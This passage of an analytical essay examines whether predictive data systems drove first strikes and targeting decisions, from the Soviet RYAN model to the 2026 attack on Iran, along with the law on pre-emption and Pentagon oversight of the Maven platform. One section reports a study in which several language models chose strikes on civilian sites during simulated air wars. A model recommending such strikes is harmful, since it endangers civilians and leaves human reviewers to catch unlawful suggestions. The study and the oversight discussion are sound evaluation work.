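The decisions of real governments are better evidence than those of language models in simulated conflicts, where nothing real is at stake. Four cases are relevant: the Soviet search for signs of an American nuclear attack in the 1980s, American drone strikes on people not identified by name, and the attacks on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026. The questions for each case are what the system produced, who saw it, what other reasons the decision-makers had, and whether they would have decided differently without it. The last question is the hardest, because a government can attack soon after reading an alarming report but for reasons it settled on months earlier.

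### RYAN and the war scare of 1983

RYAN took its name from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He made the search for warning signs the agency's top priority. The effort combined a computer model that compared Soviet and American power with a worldwide watch for preparations for an attack.

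The fullest public account of the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government released in part in 2015. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed American and British officials. It reports that the KGB built the model in the 1970s around some 40,000 weighted elements. These reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received the results once a month.

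The model set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it.

| Soviet score | What it meant to the KGB's experts |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score in 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerous inferiority: the KGB and the military would tell the leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

In a partly censored passage, the board adds that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of falling below 40. The country came within five points of that threshold, but the board found no evidence that the Politburo had based any contingency plans on the model, and could not tell how far it influenced the leaders' thinking. Almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspects that this made a numerical answer attractive to them.

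The score measured Soviet strength relative to American strength, not American intentions. KGB analysts treated it as a warning of war because they assumed that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. If Soviet power stayed at 60 units while economic growth raised American power from 100 to 133, the score would fall from 60 to 45 even if no American general had considered an attack. By 1984 the score was well below the supposedly safe level and no attack had come, which should have counted against the assumption.

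The KGB relied on people to watch for preparations. In February 1983 its headquarters sent the London station, and others in NATO countries, a standing order to look for signs of a nuclear attack. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes an attached list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks, which included finding out how much blood the blood banks held and watching the heads of churches and banks. A later catalogue listed 292 indicators, some of which concerned the White House car park. General VanHerck's software would monitor the same kind of sign nearly forty years later.

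A list of 292 indicators will produce false alarms because of its length alone. If each indicator had a 1 percent chance of appearing on an ordinary day, about three would appear per day on average, and an analyst who expected an attack would almost always have something to report.

The KGB made this worse by requiring its stations to report every two weeks, whether or not they had learned anything. According to the advisory board, none of the political officers in London who worked on RYAN believed that an attack was close, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. But the station sent alarming reports anyway, to satisfy headquarters. Oleg Gordievsky, an officer there who was secretly working for Britain, called the result a vicious circle, in which Moscow was alarmed by the reports it had demanded and then demanded more. Faster computers would not have helped, because they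 would only have processed the same insincere reports sooner.

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet response was unusually large. The advisory board lists more than 36 intelligence flights, a heightened alert for air forces in East Germany and Poland, and helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Soviet commanders also suspended all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

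The board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that at least some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO attack, but said the depth of the concern was "difficult to gauge". The National Security Archive (2015), the Washington research group that fought for twelve years to get the review released, was less cautious and announced that the review "reveals that the 1983 War Scare was real".

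The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that Soviet leaders never considered a pre-emptive strike. He found that the Politburo spent its first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, entirely on domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said that the exercise had never come to its attention. Soviet officers were listening to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order. East Germany had a spy inside NATO's headquarters who reported no preparations for war. When Stanislav Petrov dismissed the satellite alarm six weeks earlier, the General Staff accepted his judgement at once, which suggests that it did not expect an imminent attack.

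Miles also argues that RYAN was still a research project. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German counterpart that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The Warsaw Pact's intelligence services did not settle on the 292 indicators until 1986.

This is hard to reconcile with the advisory board's account of a model whose results were already going to the Politburo every month. The two accounts may describe different things, since the score of relative power came before the attempt to combine hundreds of indicators by computer. If so, the leaders may have been receiving discouraging scores for years while the system meant to detect an actual attack barely worked.

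Miles has better evidence than the board about what Soviet leaders believed, because he used East German and Czechoslovak archives, while the board relied on Western files and defectors. But the KGB's own archives remain closed, and much of the testimony comes from retired officials who would be unlikely to admit that they had nearly started a nuclear war over an exercise. One of his arguments also depends on a disputed date. He says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, and the Soviets would have been unlikely to relax then if they feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack. The board suggests that the alert ended by 11 November, when the exercise was finishing.

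Soviet leaders would probably have been frightened without RYAN. Their senior commanders had lived through Germany's surprise attack in 1941, and they calculated that the American Pershing II missiles, due in West Germany at the end of 1983, would cut their warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. RYAN may have added to this fear, but it did not lead to an attack, and Schaefer thinks it plausible that the anxiety it fed helped to turn the Soviet government towards disarmament under Gorbachev.

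People inside the programme saw the danger of a false warning. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a KGB deputy director, met Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief. According to Schaefer and colleagues, Shapkin worried about "the problem of not getting deceived" by indicators. Wolf's record of the talks, *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), concerns a new system for early detection, so the two services were still designing the system said to have caused the supposed crisis nine months after it happened.

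The American side of the episode may be more instructive. The officers in charge of Able Archer saw parts of the Soviet forces going on unusual alert and chose not to raise their own alert level. The advisory board thought they were right but had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what the Soviet moves might mean. It criticised American analysts for settling on one explanation, that the Soviets were only making propaganda. It wanted them to weigh each possible explanation by how likely it was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Similar quantities set the threshold for striking first, although here they were a reason not to act.

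### Signature strikes

A signature strike targets people whose behaviour fits a pattern that analysts associate with militants, such as carrying weapons near a suspected training camp. The attacker does not know their names. The United States carried out many of these strikes in Pakistan from about 2008, and later in Yemen. Israel's Lavender system, by contrast, rates people whose identities the army already knows.

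Analysts did most of this work by watching drone video, listening to phones and drawing conclusions, which did not require a modern data platform. But the National Security Agency tried to automate part of it. Slides that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2015 describe SKYNET, a program that rated phone users in Pakistan by how closely their travel and calls resembled those of al-Qaeda's couriers. One of the highest scorers was Ahmad Zaidan, the Islamabad bureau chief of the television network Al Jazeera, who travelled to interview militants.

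In a test described in the slides, the program was set to catch half of the couriers and wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of everyone else. Among 55 million phone users, that rate would produce about 99,000 false matches. A refined version cut the rate to 0.008 percent, which would still leave about 4,400, probably far more than the number of real couriers. No public evidence shows that a SKYNET score led directly to a strike, and an agency could reasonably use such a list to decide whom to investigate. But phone data clearly did more than start investigations. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of who called whom, when and from where.

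A drone strike in January 2015 shows how little a pattern may reveal. The United States hit a compound near the Afghan border that the CIA believed al-Qaeda was using. The White House later admitted that the strike had killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto, and that hundreds of hours of surveillance had given no sign of them. It also killed Ahmed Farouq, an American member of al-Qaeda. Officials appear to have been right that al-Qaeda was using the compound, but they did not know that Farouq or the hostages were there.

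Of the four cases, this one has the clearest link between inference from data and a decision to kill. Without the pattern, officials would usually have had no reason to attack those people. However, officials themselves had first decided that a pattern was enough. Many of the strikes were also preventive, since a man who fits the profile of a militant may have no attack planned. The campaign shows that a government will act on such inferences about individuals when it expects little retaliation. It is much weaker evidence that a government would start a war with another state on the same basis.

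### The inspectors' software and the attack of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found Iran in breach of its obligations. Several commentators have since argued that Palantir's software produced the case for the attack. Their argument starts with MOSAIC, which is real software, but relies on further steps that nobody has documented.

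MOSAIC stands for Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology. Safeguards are the inspections and other checks the IAEA uses to make sure that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons. According to the IAEA (2018), the project began in 2015, took three years, cost €41 million and employed 150 in-house professionals. Abazi and Coyne (2018), two of the agency's staff, explain in *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)* that it replaced a 20-year-old mainframe with custom-built applications.

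MOSAIC was the name of a whole IAEA software overhaul, so calling it "Palantir's MOSAIC platform" is misleading. According to a 2017 agency document, it included more than 20 software projects. Much of it was ordinary office software. One part was a secure portal, which the IAEA tested for receiving governments' declarations. Another helped inspectors plan and report their visits. A third, the Collaborative Analysis Platform, let staff search and cross-check information from inspections, satellite images and public sources.

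BloombergQuint's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018) reports that Palantir spent years adapting its predictive-policing software for IAEA inspectors. Citing IAEA documents, the article places the software at the "analytical core" of MOSAIC, where it turned databases of classified information into maps of the ties between people, places and nuclear material. The software seems to be the analysis platform or a component of it.

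PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025) goes further and describes MOSAIC as a $50 million project for which the agency had contracted Palantir. But that figure is apparently the price of the whole renovation, since €41 million was worth roughly $50 million in 2018. Palantir is unlikely to have received all of it, because the agency had 150 of its own people on the project. None of these accounts gives Palantir's share.

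In the same Bloomberg report, the head of a British firm that advises governments on verification warned that a false assumption fed into the system could lead to "convincing yourself that shadows are real". The warning mattered in 2018 because Israel had just announced that it had obtained a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents, which inspectors would have to assess. If some were forged, software that linked them to real people and places could make them look better supported than they were.

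TRANSCEND Media Service's *The Key Nuclear Allegation That Started the Iran-Israeli War* says that Mosaic's data shaped the IAEA's report on Iran of 31 May 2025, and that Mosaic's algorithm looks for hostile intent in indirect clues. Byline Times' *Palantir's Double Conflict of Interest in the War Against Iran* (2026) says instead that Mosaic flagged a surge of enriched uranium between 6 and 12 June, which "reportedly formed the basis of Israel's intelligence", but it cites no document for this.

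These cannot be the same piece of evidence, because a surge in June could not have shaped a report written in May. Inspectors also measure enriched uranium by weighing and sampling it, and a program that reads social media and maps people's connections would add little to that. The journalist Kit Klarenberg, who thinks MOSAIC gave Israel a pretext, writes that the May report offered no new evidence and concerned activities "dating back decades" at three sites, so if he is right, the agency did not need a prediction to write it.

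Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has denied the claim. According to a machine-written summary on Citizen Portal (2025) of a UN briefing, he said in October 2025 that AI helps filter and order information but inspectors draw the conclusions. He has an obvious interest in defending his agency. However, on 17 June 2025, four days after the attack began, he said the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. If Palantir's software had indicated that Iran was building one, Grossi was publicly contradicting it during the war the software had supposedly caused.

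Israel also had its own reasons to attack and its own intelligence. On the first day of the attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that he had ordered preparations in November 2024, more than six months before the report. The IAEA board's resolution, which member governments passed by 19 votes to 3, made the attack easier to justify and may have affected its date, but Israel would probably have attacked without it.

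The American decision to join in depended even less on a formal assessment. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Trump rejected this, and by June Gabbard had moved towards his position. Byline Times relays a report that nobody in the American agencies had the chance to check the sources of the new intelligence Israel supplied.

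Palantir's tool may still have contributed to the May report by helping inspectors choose which old sites to ask about. The IAEA could settle this by publishing which findings relied on the tool. The evidence so far supports the claim that Palantir supplied the inspectors with analytical software, but not the claim that the software produced the case for war.

### The attack of February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, during talks on its nuclear programme. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and an estimated 40 officials. Israel called the attack pre-emptive, and American officials spoke of an imminent threat.

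The next day, administration officials told congressional staff in closed briefings that no intelligence suggested Iran was about to attack American forces first. According to IBTimes UK's *Officials Acknowledge No US Intel Showed Iran Was About to Strike* (2026), which draws partly on Reuters, they described a more general concern about Iran's missiles and the armed groups it supports. IBTimes UK's *Defense Officials Undercut 'Imminent Threat' Narrative* (2026) relays a CNN report that Pentagon briefers made an exception, saying Iran might strike American bases if Israel attacked it. These accounts come from unnamed people, but Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, said much the same on the record after a classified briefing.

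The administration's other warnings also went beyond what its own agencies and officials had found.

| Public claim | What officials or intelligence sources reported |
|---|---|
| Iran's missiles would "soon" be able to reach the United States | Iran could have a usable long-range missile by 2035 if it decided to build one |
| Iran was "probably a week away" from material for a bomb | Iran was not enriching uranium, and restoring the capacity would take far longer than a week |
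| Iran posed an imminent threat to American forces | No intelligence showed that Iran planned to strike first, unless Israel attacked it |

The June 2025 attack had made some of these claims harder to check. Iran then barred inspectors from certain damaged sites, and by March 2026 they had lacked access to key facilities for more than eight months. Grossi said that month that the agency saw no structured programme to build a weapon, but it could no longer verify that Iran was not diverting nuclear material. A preventive attack can deprive a government of the information it needs to judge whether another attack is necessary.

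On 2 March Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, gave a different justification, saying that the imminent threat was Iran's expected response to an Israeli attack. This is closer to real pre-emption, as Schelling described it, than the claims about missiles. If, for example, Israel had been 90 percent likely to attack and Iran 80 percent likely to respond by hitting American bases, the chance of an Iranian attack would have been 72 percent. That is above the 57 percent threshold in the earlier example of a government with fast targeting. But if Washington could have persuaded Israel, its ally, to wait, the chance would have dropped close to zero without anyone bombing Iran. Senator Andy Kim raised a related objection, that any Iranian threat was probably a reaction to the American military build-up in the region.

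A false prediction from a data platform does not seem to have set off this war. If the Maven Smart System or a similar system had warned of an Iranian attack, the administration would have had good reason to cite the warning, but its officials told Congress that no such intelligence existed. Trump told Axios that his two main reasons for attacking were Iran's long record of links to attacks around the world and its conduct in the talks, from which he concluded that "they don't really want a deal". Neither reason required a prediction from software.

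Intelligence analysts seem to have had little influence on Trump's decision to attack Iran. In RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* (2026), Dan Lomas and Matthew Savill write that the CIA warned that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guard might replace Khamenei. American intelligence officials thought Israel's plans to topple the regime "detached from reality". Trump went ahead, in their view, on instinct and the advice of a small circle, after the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had raised his expectations of what a quick operation could achieve. Much of this comes from leaks, and officials who leak after a war has gone badly may want to be remembered as having opposed it. Still, the warnings fit what happened, since the regime survived.

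Intelligence did affect the timing. In the days before the attack, the CIA reportedly located Khamenei with "high fidelity" and shared the information with Israel. RUSI calls this decisive in the decision to strike immediately. As with the 1981 raid on Osirak, some of the urgency came from a closing opportunity rather than from anything the enemy was about to do. Better surveillance can create this kind of pressure, because a government that doesn't know where an enemy leader is has no such opportunity to lose. But RUSI credits the discovery to years of work with human and technical sources and does not attribute it to a software platform.

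The platform's clearest effect was on the scale of the opening attack. Without MSS, American forces would presumably have struck fewer targets, or needed more people and more time. The war would probably still have begun. The United States started a preventive war against Iraq in 2003 without such a system.

It is harder to rule out that the promised scale of strikes made the war look easy to win, and so made the administration more willing to strike first. According to RUSI, the administration expected that killing Iran's leaders would probably bring a quick victory, and it played down the risk that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. American assessments later found that Iran could still field up to 70 percent of its pre-war mobile launchers. If Trump's advisers had shown him the number of targets the military could hit in a day as evidence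 that the war would be short, the platform would have helped to cause the war without predicting anything.

No public record shows that such systems led governments to strike first, and RUSI attributes the optimism to the Maduro raid, not to software. The briefing papers Trump saw in February would be the best evidence. Lawmakers who want to know whether the platform influenced the decision to go to war should ask for those papers, and in particular for any estimate of how long Iran could keep fighting after the first thousand strikes.

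## When does the law allow an attack based on a prediction?

Two bodies of law apply to an attack based on a prediction. The law on the use of force, or *jus ad bellum*, governs whether one state may attack another. International humanitarian law, or *jus in bello*, governs what its forces may attack once the fighting starts. A country can comply with one and break the other. Even if the United States had a legal right to fight Iran, the bombing of the school in Minab could be unlawful. If the war was illegal, an American pilot could still hit an Iranian missile battery without breaking humanitarian law.

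### When may a state strike first?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force between states. The main exception is the "inherent right" of self-defence in Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how long a threatened state has to wait before using force.

On the strictest reading of the law, a state has to wait until an attack against it begins, but not until the attack does damage. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, treats it as uncontroversial that a state may use force to halt an attack already under way. For example, it could bomb a launcher whose missiles were still in the air.

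Many other lawyers, and the US government, also accept the use of force against an imminent attack. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Roscini notes that lawyers still dispute whether states have a right to use force before an attack. If they do, he argues, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that the state has no time to try anything else.

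A more permissive view allows a state to strike in the "last window of opportunity", the last moment when it could still defend itself effectively, even if the enemy's attack is months away. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, preferred this view to a strict test of how soon the attack would come, according to *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), a post on a Duke University website. Under this view, according to the German international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, the enemy's leaders must have irrevocably committed themselves to attacking, and the state must have no later chance and no peaceful way to stop them.

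The best argument for the "last window of opportunity" test is that an enemy may be about to make itself immune to attack. Articles of War's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* points out that force may then become a last resort before the enemy's attack is imminent in the classic sense. But customary law depends on what states do and accept as binding, and few have accepted this test. In Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025), Kevin Jon Heller counts at most four states that have explicitly called it lawful and 120 that have explicitly rejected it. The 120 appear to come largely from joint statements by the Non-Aligned Movement, which are weaker evidence than separate legal opinions. Even so, four states are too few to show that the law has changed.

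Attacks on merely possible threats have even less support. When Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. According to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, the United States held that one country may not attack another solely because the other has the capacity to destroy it.

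### What can a probability score add?

Suppose a platform reports a 90 percent chance that a neighbouring country will invade. That number means little without the period it covers. If the period is the next year and the risk is the same every day, the chance of an invasion tomorrow is only about 0.6 percent. The table assumes that each report is accurate and that the response would be proportionate.

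| What the software reports | If the law requires an actual attack | If it accepts an imminent attack | If it accepts the last window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles are in the air | Force is lawful | Force is lawful | Force is lawful |
| A 90 percent chance of invasion tonight, with no other way to stop it | Unlawful | Arguably lawful | Arguably lawful |
| A 90 percent chance of invasion within a year | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful only if the enemy is committed to attacking and no later chance will come |
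| A rival could build a dangerous weapon within five years | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful without evidence of a decision to use it |

Under the strictest reading of the law, no forecast of a first attack is enough to justify an attack in response. Software could still help a state establish that an attack has begun, who launched it and whether more will follow. The likelihood of further attacks matters legally because a state may respond to an attack that has ended if it was part of a continuing campaign. Roscini compares predicting further attacks to the way some American courts use software to assess whether a defendant will reoffend.

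Lawyers who accept force against an imminent attack could treat a predictive score as evidence, but probably not as sufficient evidence. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) doubt that software can learn to predict conventional attacks well. States have recognised relatively few armed attacks since 1945, and these differ so much that past attacks may not help predict the next one. Programmers would also have to encode disputed legal ideas such as necessity, and a state with a permissive view of self-defence would choose different training examples from a state with a stricter view.

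Deeks and colleagues object to software that reports a 90 percent chance of attack without giving the evidence. They want it to show evidence such as satellite images of troop movements and the other country's past behaviour, so that leaders can add what they know and notice what is missing. They argue that other states would not accept the explanation that "We went to war because the computer told us to". Roscini agrees that showing the evidence is the minimum. Without it, a government would struggle to defend itself before the International Court of Justice, which has held that the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective".

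Software could also have benefits. Health officials routinely compare the harm from false alarms with the harm from missed cases. Deeks and colleagues doubt that leaders considering war are as careful, but suggest that software might encourage them to be. Roscini adds that a state must judge necessity on all the information reasonably available, so AI could raise the standard of care. For example, a government would struggle to claim that it did not know enemy troops were returning to barracks if its platform held an image of them doing so.

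Earlier warning can weaken the legal case for an immediate strike. A government that learns of an invasion three days ahead has time to go to the Security Council or try other measures short of war, so it cannot easily claim it had "no choice of means".

The last-window view gives a platform more influence. Leaders may have good evidence that the window is closing, such as images of launchers about to move into tunnels that bombs can't reach, and let it make up for poor evidence that the enemy intends to use the launchers. If a rival is 80 percent likely to build a weapon and 5 percent likely to use it unprovoked once it has one, the chance of an unprovoked attack is 4 percent, but a platform might display only the 80 percent figure.

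Some scholars suggest that if AI predicts the future better than people do, the law should let states act earlier. Roscini replies that this mistakes probability for certainty. He argues that international politics, unlike chess, has no limited set of moves, and that the further off an expected attack is, the more time there is to find a peaceful solution. The poor record of systems that forecast new wars supports his argument.

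### The attack on Iran in February 2026

The American government's fullest legal defence of the attack did not depend on a prediction. In a statement of 21 April 2026, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, argued that the United States had been in an armed conflict with Iran since at least June 2025, and probably for years. On this view, the United States did not have to show that a new attack was imminent, and Rubinstein expressly did not rely on imminence. If he is right, a data platform that found no sign of a coming Iranian attack would have made no legal difference.

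Several lawyers support this theory. The Duke post quotes the law professors Geoff Corn and Orde Kittrie. They argue that Iran's attacks on American forces, directly and through armed groups, had already triggered a right of self-defence, and that this right continues until Iran can no longer attack or no longer wants to.

The post also defends the strikes under the last-window test, citing Secretary of State Marco Rubio's warning that "in about a year or a year and a half" Iran would have too many missiles and drones for anyone to act against it. But that estimate left about a year to act, so the strikes were not obviously the last opportunity. *Legal Position* (2026), by the Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an Israeli advocacy group, goes further and calls the Iranian threat imminent.

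Just Security's reply to Rubinstein points out that President Trump had declared an "Official END" to the June 2025 war, and that Omani mediators had expected talks to continue the week after the February attack. It also raises a serious objection to the theory, arguing that Rubinstein confuses humanitarian law with the law on when states may start a war. He used the ICRC's test for when a conflict ends, but that test determines how long humanitarian law applies, and the ICRC avoids judging who may start a war. Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict before February 2022, but that did not make Russia's full-scale invasion lawful.

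Rubio's earlier argument, that Iran would respond to an Israeli attack by striking American bases, has a different flaw. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* concludes that a state cannot claim self-defence against the expected response to an attack it is helping to plan. The United States had spent months preparing the strikes with Israel.

Most international lawyers who have commented seem to side with the critics. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen describe a "broad consensus" that the attack was illegal, but note that many governments reacted mildly or supported it. According to Middle East Eye, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic says the strikes appear unlawful even if the law allows force against an imminent attack, because nobody has shown that Iran intended to attack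 or was about to.

### What may forces attack during a war?

Once a war has begun, humanitarian law allows an army to bomb a barracks while everyone inside is asleep, because a target does not have to be about to attack. The principle of distinction requires the army to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians generally lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, so a forecast that a civilian will join in next month does not make him a lawful target today.

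Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building's former use as a barracks is therefore not enough. If attackers doubt whether a school or house is serving a military purpose, they must presume that it is not. They must also presume that a person is a civilian if they are in doubt.

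Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify a target, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack likely to cause excessive harm. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, notes that lawyers widely regard these rules as binding customary law.

### How certain does a commander have to be?

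The protocol sets no percentage for how certain an attacker must be. The American standard, according to the Minab analysis, is a reasonable belief held in good faith, because commanders can act only on the information they have at the time. A system's average accuracy cannot justify such a belief about every target on its list. Suppose software marks 1,000 men as fighters and is right about 90 percent of them. The chance that a man is a fighter might be 99 percent for 800 of them and only 54 percent for the other 200. The presumption of civilian status ought to protect those 200, but a commander who knows only the average cannot tell which men they are.

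The presumption also helps only if somebody has a doubt. A functioning school should have been an easy case, but the database used for the Minab strike listed the building as part of a military base. An officer has little reason to doubt a label that shows neither its age nor its source. The Minab analysis warns that a system such as Maven could have given the error "a false aura of analytical confidence", even if it did not create the error.

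Old data can still be good evidence. A ten-year-old record of a runway is probably right, but a two-hour-old record of a truck may be useless because the truck may have moved. But the school in Minab was a fixed building, and planners could have checked it against unclassified satellite images. The Minab analysis considers the failure to do so a violation of the duty to take precautions, separate from the violation of distinction. American forces made a similar mistake in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map.

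A violation is not necessarily a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would have to prove that someone intentionally attacked a civilian object. An officer who trusted a wrong label had no such intention. The analysis suggests that a court-martial for dereliction of duty would be more realistic, since it could rest on negligence. But prosecutors would still have to link the failure to a particular person, which is difficult when an analyst, a database manager, a lawyer and a commander have each relied on someone else's work.

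An unexplained software recommendation can be a good reason to look more closely at a building, but it is more doubtful that it can justify an attack. Armies have long used sources they cannot fully question, such as informants, and they judge them by their record and by whether other evidence supports their claims. They could treat software the same way if they knew how often it was wrong in similar conditions. A commander who knows neither why the software made a recommendation nor how often it is wrong can hardly form a reasonable belief from its output alone.

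### Does faster software raise the standard?

What is feasible depends partly on the time and resources available. Roscini's point about AI and the standard of care concerns decisions to go to war, but similar reasoning could apply to targets. If a program can compare a target list with public maps in minutes, a commander who has it but does not run it will struggle to argue that the check was not feasible. Palantir's decision to add functions that flag errors in the intelligence behind a target may therefore make the next such mistake harder to excuse. This reasoning would also require a well-equipped army to check more than a poor one, which seems fair.

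Planners who had months to prepare for a war whose starting date their side chose could have checked the fixed targets before launching the first missile. If comparing a building with recent images took ten minutes, checking 1,000 buildings would take about 167 hours, roughly a week's work for four people. Commanders could argue that a campaign of 1,000 strikes a day leaves no time for more checks. That is reasonable when a mobile launcher is about to fire, but it is a weak excuse for fixed targets.

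### Do language models choose lawful targets?

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1) in simulated air wars. In each simulation, one model played six fictional nations for 14 turns. Each nation could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five actions were strikes on civilian sites, and five were strikes on "dual-use" sites such as power stations. Humanitarian law has no "dual-use" category, so a power station is either a military objective or a civilian object, depending on the circumstances.

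Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. He gave every strike on a civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll, which was the average from three real attacks.

All three models chose civilian targets, with "breach rates" between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The strikes that Drinkall scored were expected to kill an average of 28.4 people for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Across the models, average expected deaths rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have made the models look more restrained.

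These strikes were a small share of the models' actions. Six nations taking three actions in each of 14 turns would make 252 choices, and about 42 of them would be civilian strikes if picked at random. But a deliberate attack on a civilian object is unlawful no matter how many lawful actions accompany it. Drinkall points out that humanitarian law binds people, not models, so the results indicate how often a human would have to reject a model's suggestions.

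Drinkall used general-purpose models rather than ones adapted for military use, and AI companies have since released much stronger models. The simulations also identified which sites were civilian. A model that never chose a civilian site in this test could still recommend bombing a school that a database had mislabelled, as in Minab.

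## Who checks how the platforms are used?

Humanitarian law requires attackers to verify their targets, but this rule protects people only if somebody can find out whether attackers followed it. Many bodies can examine how armed forces use data platforms, but most can only ask questions or make recommendations, and hardly any can stop a strike or suspend a system.

### Inside the Pentagon

The Pentagon's main rule on AI and force is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. Toh (2025) explains in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* that the directive's strictest safeguard, a review by senior leaders before development begins, applies only to autonomous weapons. The Maven Smart System (MSS) leaves the choice of target to a person, so it is not subject to this review, although it may affect far more strikes than a small autonomous drone.

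The directive also sets lighter rules for semi-autonomous weapons, including those that point out possible targets to an operator or rank targets the operator has selected. MSS does both, but the Pentagon can argue that MSS is planning software rather than a weapon. That argument is weaker if the software sends an approved target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, as Palantir representatives have described.

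Even where the directive applies, its central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). People also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

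A directive is only department policy, so the department's leaders can waive or rewrite it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 makes this more likely. Oliverio reports that it calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its workflows around current AI. A review procedure is one of those workflows. The strategy also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and it treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than deploying imperfect AI. In June, President Trump ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI even faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

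Responsibility for MSS used to be split. From 2022, according to CSIS, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency handled imagery and computer vision, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licences and managed the functions that work with text. In his March 2026 memo, Feinberg gave the office 30 days to take over the rest and asked for options for a permanent home in a new office for joint command and control. Having one owner makes it clearer who should answer for a failure. But the Chief Digital and AI Office is also supposed to spread the system through the armed forces, and its head, Cameron Stanley, is the system's best-known advocate, so the office should not be the only one evaluating it.

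The Pentagon has an independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense. Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025, and the Arms Control Association reports that the latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. A smaller office would have difficulty testing software that changes every few weeks.

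Ordinary tests could also miss the kind of failure that contributed to the school bombing in Minab. If MSS displays an outdated record as the database holds it, the software is working as designed. Testers would have to plant outdated records to catch this failure.

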